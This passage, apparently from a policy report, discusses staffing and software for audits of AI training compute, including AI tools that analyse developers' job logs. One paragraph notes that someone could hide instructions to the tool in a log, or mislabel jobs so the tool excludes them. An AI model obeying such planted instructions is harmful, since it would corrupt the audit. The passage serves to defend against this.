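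The nationality barrier is the cheapest to lower, because no current law appears to require clearance for these audits. Removing it would double the original 90 to 180. Doubling the share of people who accept the pay would have the same effect, but raising pay by $150,000 a year for each of the six engineers and machine learning specialists in the budget would cost $900,000, and nobody knows whether that would be enough. Ignoring every conflict of interest would raise the total only to 150 and could make the audits worthless.

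Dropping the nationality rule would leave between three and four candidates for the cluster engineer roles. Also doubling the share who would accept the pay would leave seven or eight. Borrowing engineers would largely avoid the pay barrier.

### What software could do

Ordinary software can already do much of the log analysis, such as adding up chip-hours, linking a chain of jobs into one run, comparing checkpoint times with electricity readings and flagging gaps. AI tools could also adapt this software to each developer's log format and suggest which jobs contributed to the final model. Brundage and colleagues favour automating audit procedures where possible, provided people can audit the automated steps. They also suggest that AI could summarise sensitive records so auditors need not see the originals.

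Software would save time for cluster engineers, whose skills are the scarcest. Suppose an engineer spends ten of their 15 days per run on logs, and software cuts this to four, including two for checking its output. Over 20 runs, that would free 120 of the engineers' 300 days, though audits would still need an engineer.

People would still have to count chips, question staff, and decide whether a disputed experiment contributed to the model and whether an error matters near the threshold. A developer writes its own job names, so an AI tool that reads them could accept "failed experiment" as fact. Someone could also hide instructions to the tool in the log. An auditor should treat job names as claims and test them against the saved checkpoints.

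Auditors can limit the damage from wrongly excluded jobs by reviewing the jobs the tool excluded, starting with the largest. In the invented run, they could stop once the unreviewed jobs totaled less than 4.6×10^23 FLOP, because the run would remain below 10^26 FLOP even if the tool had been wrong about all of them. This only works if the logs are complete, which the tool cannot verify from the logs alone.

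The choice of AI tool also matters. Sending a developer's logs to an AI service run by a competitor would expose secrets the team had promised to protect, and using the developer's own model would give the developer a part in its own audit. Running the model on a computer in the reading room avoids the first problem, and choosing one made by a company unrelated to the developer avoids the second.

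The body that accredits auditors could add known errors to logs from a supercomputing centre, test each tool on them, and repeat the test after every update. It would need to keep those logs secret so that nobody could tune a tool to pass. During an audit, the independent reviewer could ask the second cluster engineer to recalculate part of the total from the raw logs without the tool.
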